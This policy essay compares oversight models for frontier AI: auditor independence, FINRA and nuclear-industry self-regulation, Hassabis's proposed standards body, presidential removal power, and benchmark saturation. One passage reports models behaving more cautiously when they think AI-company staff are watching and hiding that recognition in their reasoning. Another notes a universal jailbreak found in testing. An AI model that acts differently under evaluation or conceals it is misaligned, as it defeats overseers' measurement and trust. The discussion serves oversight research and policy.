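Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. Accenture has been Anthropic's business partner since at least December 2025, when the two announced a joint effort to sell services based on Anthropic's Claude models. SEC rules would generally stop an accounting firm from auditing a business partner. Accenture almost certainly gets only a tiny share of its revenue from Anthropic, but Andersen also got only a tiny share from Enron and still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

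Someone in government could read the report without the redactions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. A law could instead require every evaluator to send a regulator an unredacted copy of its report in confidence. Rival developers would learn nothing as long as the regulator kept it private, and the public would know that someone besides the evaluator had seen the evidence.

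### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and accreditation

The fullest American proposal for changing who hires AI auditors is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would have Congress create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditing firms, collects fees from developers and assigns an auditor to each job. This resembles the Gujarat reforms, except that developers would opt in to the fees, while the factories in Gujarat could not opt out. If joining is voluntary, developers that expect a bad report, who most need an independent auditor, can stay away.

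Illinois has a possible way around this problem. Its law lets the state charge large developers a compulsory fee to cover the cost of running the system, and legislators could extend that fee to pay for audits. The industry would still fund the audits, as it funds FINRA, but no developer could withhold its share from an auditor it disliked.

Who assigns the auditor also matters. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. An honest but damaging report would lose it the contract, and with it $10 million. If inspectors recheck one audit in five and catch every false report they recheck, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter a false report, since 0.2 × $50 million is $10 million. But if a clearinghouse assigns the auditors, an honest report costs the firm nothing, and a much smaller penalty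 is enough.

Congress has considered assigned auditors before. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new mortgage security or similar product. The final law asked the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. Critics argued that agencies would have less reason to do good work if they were assigned business regardless, and that investors might treat an official assignment as a government endorsement. The first objection is serious, but Gujarat's repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses suggest that paying auditors more for being right could address it.

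Repeat checks of AI models would need some care. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they thought they were talking to, and were more cautious with AI companies' employees. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. A second team might therefore get the same misleadingly good result as the first unless both teams disguised their identities.

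Developers can also reasonably object to assigned auditors, because they would have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen and might not trust. Accreditation could help if it included security checks and barred auditors from working for a rival soon afterwards. But big accounting firms could meet accreditation's paperwork requirements more easily than a small group of specialists like METR, and the public might put too much faith in an official seal before anyone knows what a good AI audit looks like.

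The hardest problem may be finding enough auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the team that built the model. He also said auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But law professor Lilian Edwards called placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

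METR's work on the November assessment totaled only about half a year of one person's time, and even its embedded team of six is less than half the size of the Federal Reserve's team at a large bank. With so few experts available, a clearinghouse might have to send one team to several competing developers, which would increase the worry about secrets, or limit each audit to part of a company's work.

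## Can an industry-funded body police its own members?

An industry-funded body can police its members, but mainly when membership is compulsory and a government agency is ready to act in its place. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, can fine firms and put them out of business, though critics say it is too lenient with the largest. A private inspectorate for nuclear plants has a better reputation, partly because every operator fears an accident at somebody else's plant. AI developers have less reason to care about each other's safety, and Hassabis's plan for an AI version of FINRA would start with voluntary membership.

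### How FINRA works

FINRA dates from 2007, but its predecessor began policing brokers in 1939. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong. By its own count, FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work in them. Its examiners can demand a member's records and question its staff. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends the business.

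FINRA writes its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally has to approve them and can add to them or delete them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and the public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member. The chairman can still come from the industry. In May 2026, the chairman was Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

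Members fund FINRA, partly through fees that rise with their revenue and trading. FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion for 2026. Business was good enough in 2025 that FINRA gave members $150 million in rebates (FINRA, 2026), about twice the $74.2 million it imposed in fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The rebates suggest that fines are a small cost to the industry as a whole, but they don't prove that FINRA is lenient, since it is a non-profit that aims to break even.

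### Does FINRA punish its members enough?

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before, while fines, repayments to customers and surrendered profits together rose 77% to $154 million. Fines alone also rose, but they would have fallen by 15% without a $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. FINRA expelled four firms and barred 182 people from the industry in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*.

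Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is not looking as hard, so what happens to offenders is more informative. In 2019 the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught kept their jobs, and 44% of those who lost them had industry jobs again within a year.

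*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints about FINRA's treatment of large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks the fines are so low that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, a consulting firm that advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 deserved it. Small brokers say that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). The complaints about large and small firms could both be true, because a fine that ruins a small broker may be a minor expense for a big one.

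FINRA's own review of Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud found in 2009 that its staff had received credible warnings for years. The SEC, a government agency, had received warnings for even longer, so it is not clear that government oversight would have worked better.

### How much power can a private body have?

American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private regulator of horse racing because the government agency overseeing it couldn't change its rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks.

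FINRA faced a similar challenge when it tried to expel a broker called Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In 2024 an appeals court held that it probably couldn't do so before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a dilemma for a similar body for AI. Under loose government control, the body might wield public power without answering to the public, but tight control would bring the appeals and delays that people wanted to avoid by making it private.

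Government control over the securities industry's self-regulation has steadily tightened. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after repeated failures, Congress gave the SEC much wider powers to review and rewrite the private bodies' rules. An AI body would probably also come under tighter government control after its first serious failure.

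### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, America's nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The government's resident inspectors check whether a plant follows the rules, while INPO compares it with the best plants in the industry.

Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch people work, question managers and give the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but once a year it goes through them plant by plant at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant did poorly hears the grade in front of the others.

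A bad grade also costs an operator money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why nuclear companies accepted oversight from a body they funded. After Three Mile Island, operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even a well-run company had a reason to care about the worst-run one. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor.

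Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a company fix its plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom, the Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on shift, for years, and the company's managers kept promising improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant in 1987. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant.

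American plants improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000, and the share of their maximum output that plants produced rose from 56% to 88%. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined at once, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison. Over the same period, the NRC also tightened its rules and put more inspectors into plants, operators gained experience, and some poor performers closed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers, which gave owners more to gain from keeping reactors running, were associated with an increase of about 10% in operating performance.

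INPO has missed problems too. Its teams visited Davis-Besse in Ohio, yet nobody discovered the hole in the reactor's lid until 2002. Outsiders can't easily check INPO's judgement because of its secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

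The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that independent experts would hold a majority on the board and that Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of 2026.

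| Question | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | Members elect most industry governors; the board chooses the rest | Nuclear companies, whose executives sit on the board | Left open; most of the board would be independent |
| Who pays them? | Members, through compulsory fees | Members | Mostly the industry |
| What may they see? | Members' records and staff | Plants, records and staff | Models that developers share, at first voluntarily |
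| What may they stop? | A member's business, subject to SEC review | Nothing directly | Nothing at first; later, the US release of a model that fails |
| Who may overrule them? | The SEC and the courts | Companies can reject its advice, but the NRC may step in | Left open, though the federal government would oversee it |

### Would AI companies police each other?

INPO's example suggests that self-regulation works best when members share a reputation, when leaving or being expelled would hurt them, and when a public body can step in. FINRA meets the last two conditions, but its members share less of a reputation, because a scandal at one broker may send its customers to another. That may be why FINRA relies on fines and expulsions, whereas INPO can achieve a lot by embarrassing its members.

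AI developers only partly share a reputation. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it asked OpenAI to limit its next launch, so one company's trouble spread to another. But they also compete for customers. Suppose an accident costs one developer $10 billion in lost business. Its rivals have good reason to pay for strict inspectors if frightened customers give up AI and each rival loses $3 billion, but very little reason if the customers switch and each rival gains $2 billion. A catastrophe would presumably hurt them all, but companies may find it hard to act on a danger that none of them has experienced.

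Exclusion would seriously hurt a developer in the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, because it would lose the American market for any model that failed. The threat would be much weaker in the voluntary stage. Hassabis told Axios that companies would value the prestige of being a frontier developer, which might persuade them to join but probably wouldn't make them delay a profitable model. Even a compulsory body might hesitate to exclude a developer. FINRA can expel four firms out of 3,200 with little effect on the market, but an AI body that shut out one of five leading developers would disrupt thousands of businesses.

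The voluntary stage could also last longer than Hassabis expects. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in Kahn's column that he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. The electricity industry's history supports his request. The industry ran its power grid under voluntary reliability rules from 1968, and Congress made such rules binding only in 2005, two years after companies that had broken some of them helped cause a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* still recommends the grid's present system as a template for AI, provided a technically competent government agency oversees it.

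No public body is ready to supervise an industry-funded regulator for AI. The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators but can't judge whether a model would help someone make a virus. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has more of the right expertise but no power to compel anyone, and its director resigned in July after about three months. An industry-funded AI regulator would need a public overseer that could force a model off the market, as the government did in June, but under a law that developers knew in advance.

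### What became of the White House plan

Support for Hassabis's idea grew quickly. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a similar proposal, in which the new body would report to the SEC, and by late July the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter.

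In August officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In late September the White House instead announced its voluntary accord, which leaves each company to hire its own auditor and gives no industry body the power to punish anyone.

### Five unresolved questions

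Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations while the White House was still considering the plan, thought a body like FINRA could be reasonable. Two of them had worked on AI for the government. They raised five questions that its designers would have to settle:

1. Can it be independent if the companies it judges pay for it?
2. How will it handle findings that are themselves national security secrets?
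3. Will foreign governments and the public accept its judgements?
4. Will it have guaranteed access to models, and enough people who can test them?
5. Can anyone yet measure what it is supposed to certify?

FINRA is a somewhat useful example of how to keep an oversight body independent, though Nguyen and colleagues worry that even a board with a majority of public members can drift towards the industry as those members' interests change. It is almost no help on secrecy, because brokers' records are much less dangerous than frontier models, which could help someone attack a power station. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

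Measurement may be the hardest problem. FINRA can check a broker against written rules, and INPO can compare one plant's emergency shutdowns with another's. AI is harder to measure because benchmarks go out of date quickly and a model can change after passing them. A private body might update its tests faster than an agency could, but it would still need to know what a passing score proves.

Their first recommendation is that whoever defines "safe" should take no money from AI companies, which should instead fund testing equipment that every evaluator could use. Hassabis, by contrast, would have one body, funded mostly by the industry, choose the thresholds and run the assessments. Separating those jobs would make it harder for developers to buy an easier standard, though somebody else would have to pay for writing it.

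### Is a private body better than a public agency?

Graham Steele, the former Treasury official who would give self-regulation only a narrow role, warns in an article for the Roosevelt Institute against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The institute's president, Wilkins (2026), goes further in *Fear Itself*, arguing that AI safety needs democratic oversight, with workers and civil society taking part.

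The SEC's supervision of investment banks before the 2008 crisis is evidence against voluntary membership more than against private regulators, since the SEC is a government agency. From 2004 it supervised the five largest American investment banks under a scheme they could choose to join. By late September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to other banks, and the remaining two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman then closed the scheme and said that voluntary regulation didn't work.

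Supporters of an AI version of FINRA reply that capture threatens all regulation. Technology companies already lobby in private, and *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a self-regulatory body would at least bring their influence into a formal, public process. This is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that companies should sit on the regulator's board.

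Thomas's design tries to limit the industry's influence. Membership would be compulsory. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and each new one would need majority support from both groups. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, a government supervisor could impose its own. Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. The supervisor's power matters because developers could instead agree on a weak rule that suited them all.

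Funding is a bigger problem for AI than for finance because there are so few developers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. If a body employed 150 of them and five developers split the payroll equally, each developer would pay $30 million a year and, while funding was voluntary, could threaten to withdraw its share. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

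The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One might test for biological risks under the health department, and another for cyber risks under the government's cybersecurity agency. These bodies could advise and certify, but they could block a model or punish a developer only if the government promptly reviewed the decision. That limit would make a legal challenge less likely to succeed. Having several bodies might let developers look for the most lenient evaluator, so Cato wants CAISI to set a minimum standard for all of them.

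Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money, speed and freedom to hire, but says that in practice it never does. The PCAOB, the private overseer of auditors, offers a middle course. It has long paid far more than most government agencies, but the SEC appoints its board and the audit firms have no seats on it.

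## Can an overseer stay independent of politicians?

In the United States, an overseer with real power can now stay independent of the president only if the president allows it. Since the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), presidents may dismiss, for any reason, the leaders of agencies that enforce the law, and the only exception so far is the Federal Reserve. The president could almost certainly dismiss the leaders of a new AI agency too. Some people conclude that a private body should set the standards for AI, while others think that elected officials should make decisions this important anyway.

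### Four legal protections

Congress has used four main tools to make regulators more independent of the president. A fixed term lets an official outlast the president who appointed them. A removal clause allows dismissal only *for cause*, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a disagreement about policy isn't enough. A limit on how many members can belong to one party stops a president from filling every seat with allies. Funding from outside the yearly federal budget stops politicians from punishing an unwelcome decision by cutting the agency's money the next year.

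The table gives the position before the ruling.

| Body | Fixed term | Removal only for cause | Party limit | Money outside the yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which covers competition and consumer protection | 7 years | Yes | At most 3 of 5 members | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 5 years | Yes | At most 3 of 5 | No; fees repay most of its costs, but Congress sets the budget |
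| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | 5 years | Yes | At most 3 of 5 | No |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 5 years | Not written in the law, but widely assumed | At most 3 of 5 | No |
| Federal Reserve Board | 14 years | Yes | None | Yes |
| FAA administrator | 5 years | No | None | No |
| FDA commissioner | None | No | None | No |

The heads of the FAA and the FDA, two of the agencies people most often want to copy for AI, have never had legal protection from being fired by the president. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey was still able to hold up the application to sell thalidomide for more than a year, because presidents mostly left individual drug decisions to the agency's scientists. Custom can protect an overseer as well as law can, but a president can abandon a custom without anyone else's approval.

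### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes the law required for dismissal, telling them instead that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about an FTC commissioner whom President Roosevelt had dismissed. The Court had ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and so used no executive power.

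On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues companies in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive. Of the 1935 precedent, he wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." The Court had been moving this way since at least 2010, when it struck down limits on the SEC's power to dismiss members of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors.

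A body with no executive power may still fall outside the rule. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as help for Congress. A board that investigated AI accidents and published recommendations might therefore be able to protect its members from removal by the president, though the Court didn't settle exactly which powers count as executive. The power to block a model's release would count. Congress can probably still give an AI overseer either legal independence from the president or the authority to stop a company, but not both.

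The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the Court let Cook stay in office while she fought the dismissal, and upheld the governors' protection. The majority relied on the historical example of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which had also been independent of the president.

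Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, suggests that other bodies may need a similar precedent from the country's early years. An AI agency would probably struggle to find one.

### What Congress can still do

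Congress has other ways to limit a president's control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, or require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. If a commission limits how many members can come from one party, a large enough supermajority would have to include someone from the opposition. These rules can also slow an agency or stop it from acting at all.

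Whether party-balance and supermajority rules would restrain a president depends on what happens when the agency can't decide. Suppose Congress creates an AI commission with five members, three of them from the president's party, and requires four votes to order a model off the market. A president who wants to protect a favoured developer can dismiss the two opposition members. The remaining three can't reach four votes, so the model stays on sale. If the law instead barred every new model until four members approved it, the same dismissals would keep the developer's new model off the market at least until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

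Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, warned that presidents could get around party limits by firing everyone from the other party, as Trump had done at the FTC. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress would find it difficult to take that power back, because a president could veto the bill. Anyone drafting an AI law should therefore consider how a president they distrust could use its powers.

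### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Trump began to exert control over the NRC a year before the Court approved of it. In May 2025 he ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. He also gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations, and told it to reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation carries some risk. If the NRC misses a deadline, the order caps the hourly fees it can collect from the applicant. Even then, the reactor can't open without a licence, so reviewers are under less pressure than under OpenAI's blueprint for AI, which would let the developer go ahead.

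On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals.

The best argument for the changes is the NRC's record on new plants. According to the order, only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have started commercial operation. High construction costs explain much of this, but slow reviews add to those costs. A reactor that never opens can't have an accident, but a coal plant may run in its place, and coal pollution kills people. Regulators get blamed for accidents but rarely for delays, so they have the same reason as medical review boards to be too cautious. Faster reviews seem possible. NRC staff finished the safety evaluation for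 a new type of reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27.

Critics, including the former chairman Gregory Jaczko, argue that the order endangers nuclear safety. Reviewers short of time may accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned. Commissioners who fear dismissal might similarly approve a doubtful design, even if no one in the White House asked them to. In September 2025 the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that they thought they could lose their jobs over their decisions.

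The need for faster licensing doesn't justify the dismissal, since Congress had already found another way to achieve it. In 2024 it passed a law, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate, that told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and kept the commissioners' protection from dismissal. But that protection hadn't always made the NRC strict. The commissioners had it in 2001, when the agency let the Davis-Besse plant run for months with a suspected crack in its reactor vessel. Serious accidents are so rare that it may take decades to learn whether the new arrangements are more dangerous.

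### AI oversight inside the Commerce Department

CAISI, the unit that tests frontier models, has none of the four protections. One commerce secretary set it up, and another renamed it and changed its mission in 2025 without needing a vote in Congress. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an early draft of federal AI legislation would have written CAISI into law, moved it out of the Commerce Department's standards institute and authorised $100 million a year.

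The bill that followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. One line in the bill's definitions creates the post and has the Commerce Secretary fill it. The bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that other Commerce under secretaries need Senate approval, and that the bill provides no money, no special hiring powers and very little power to charge fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing the organisations that check the largest developers.

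Congress could give some protection from removal to officials whom a department head appoints, because the Court didn't rule on them. But earlier cases allowed such protection only for officials with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An official who writes the rules for a whole industry would be unlikely to qualify.

The Under Secretary would only advise on the bill's strongest power, which would belong to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single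 incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer would get a quick hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case.

These safeguards address a real problem. Bullock notes that Anthropic got no due process when the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But the safeguards protect developers from an unjustified suspension much better than they protect the public from a failure to act.

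The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time, and the bill doesn't oblige the Secretary to act on a licensed checker's warning. Suppose a checker warns that a model can help someone spread a dangerous virus, and the Under Secretary agrees, but the president has just praised the developer at a rally. The Secretary can decline to make a finding, and the developer won't complain.

### A private standards board

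In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that a private board should set the standards for AI. The article responds to a post in which Trump called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. Every leading proposal for an agency gives final authority to an official whom the president could fire. In Gadinis's view, AI companies already have internal safety reviews but lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that they follow it.

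International accounting offers the model for an independent overseer. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it like a private club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its standards until the committee changed. In 2001 the board that writes the standards became separate from the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the bodies that run the system, but it can't veto the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use the standards.

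A president couldn't dismiss the members of a board like this, which is an advantage over an agency. The board would also be more independent of the industry than FINRA, whose members help govern it. But politicians can pressure a private board in other ways. In March 2009, when American banks were reporting huge losses on mortgage securities, members of Congress told the head of the private board that sets US accounting standards to loosen the rules for valuing those securities, or Congress would do it. The board changed its rules three weeks later.

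American companies follow that board's rules because the SEC requires it, and after the June ruling the president can probably dismiss the SEC's members at will. An AI standards board would likewise need some public body to act when a developer failed an audit. Gadinis's design might keep the White House from writing the standard, but the White House could still ignore a breach.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

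A government office with little legal protection can still produce independent findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, tests models with developers' agreement and can't block a release. In February 2025 a minister changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament didn't have to vote on either change.

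| Question | CAISI | FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The science ministry |
| Who pays them? | Congress, through the department | Left open, apart from limited fees | Parliament, through the ministry |
| What may they see? | Models that developers share | Unredacted safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Models that developers share |
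| What may they stop? | Nothing | The work of a licensed checker; only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model | Nothing |
| Who may overrule them? | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | Ministers |

Gadinis reports that the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a single method that bypasses a model's safeguards on many kinds of request), and published the result. CAISI, which has a similar legal position, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The British institute has more staff and money, and most of its people are civil servants who stay on when the government changes. But the main difference is probably that British ministers have wanted it to publish, and a future minister who didn't could quickly change that.

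### Should elected officials decide?

The democratic case against independent overseers is that voters can't remove them. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that an agency free of the president often defers to Congress instead.

This argument is stronger for AI than for most regulation. Suspending a leading model might disrupt thousands of businesses or weaken the country's defences, and leaving it in use might cost lives. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A biologist can estimate how much a model helps someone make a virus, but has no special authority to decide how much of that danger to accept for faster medical research.

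Sotomayor replied that independent agencies are also democratic, since elected Congresses created them and more than a dozen presidents accepted them. Presidents still often choose the chair and influence the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next even when its members were protected from being fired at will. But an official without that protection has a reason to give the president the advice he or she wants to hear.

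Elections are also a weak check on decisions about AI. Voters can punish a president after a disaster, but not for a warning that officials kept secret, and a president in a second term won't face them again. These objections are stronger against letting elected officials control the evidence than against letting them make the final decision. A government could decide whether to accept a risk while people it couldn't punish measured the risk and published their findings. A Commerce Secretary who left a dangerous model running would then have to explain why.

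## Where do the comparisons with AI break down?

All of these oversight models have the same few problems when applied to AI. The two worst are probably that nobody can reliably measure how dangerous an AI model is, and that nobody can recall one once its developer has published the weights. Most of the others have at least a partial precedent, though often in a field that nobody proposes as a template.

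### No reliable measure of danger

Nuclear regulators can put a number on acceptable risk. American operators must show that they expect serious damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and the French limit is ten times stricter. Engineers estimate this core damage frequency by adding up the risks from every chain of failures they can think of. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in 30 years, both backup generators might fail in one of every 500 such outages, and the crew might then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. That chain would damage the core once in 150,000 years (30 × 500 × 10).

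These figures are less reliable than they look. Backup generators can fail together, as they did at Fukushima in 2011, when seawater flooded nearly all of them. Worldwide, at least five commercial reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Still, nuclear engineers know which parts can fail and have decades of records showing how often they do.

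An AI regulator would have mostly benchmark scores to go on, and benchmarks become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get *R*, then calculate an index, exp(−*R*²), that approaches 1 as the scores bunch together. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. If the top model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, *R* is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which they class as high. If the fifth scores 80%, the index is only 0.002.

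In one study of 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. A saturated benchmark isn't always bad, because models may have mastered the task. But regulators want to know what a model can't do, and they can learn that only from tests that models still fail.

METR has had this problem with its own tests, which estimate the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new collection as "now nearly saturated". The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its margin of error was 60 hours, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Since 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion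 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Hassabis's plan to keep test questions secret may not make the tests last much longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that secrecy did little to prevent saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of developers, customers and regulators, in which private tests brought scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, so it shows only that secrecy could make scores a worse guide to customer satisfaction.

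### Models that recognise a test

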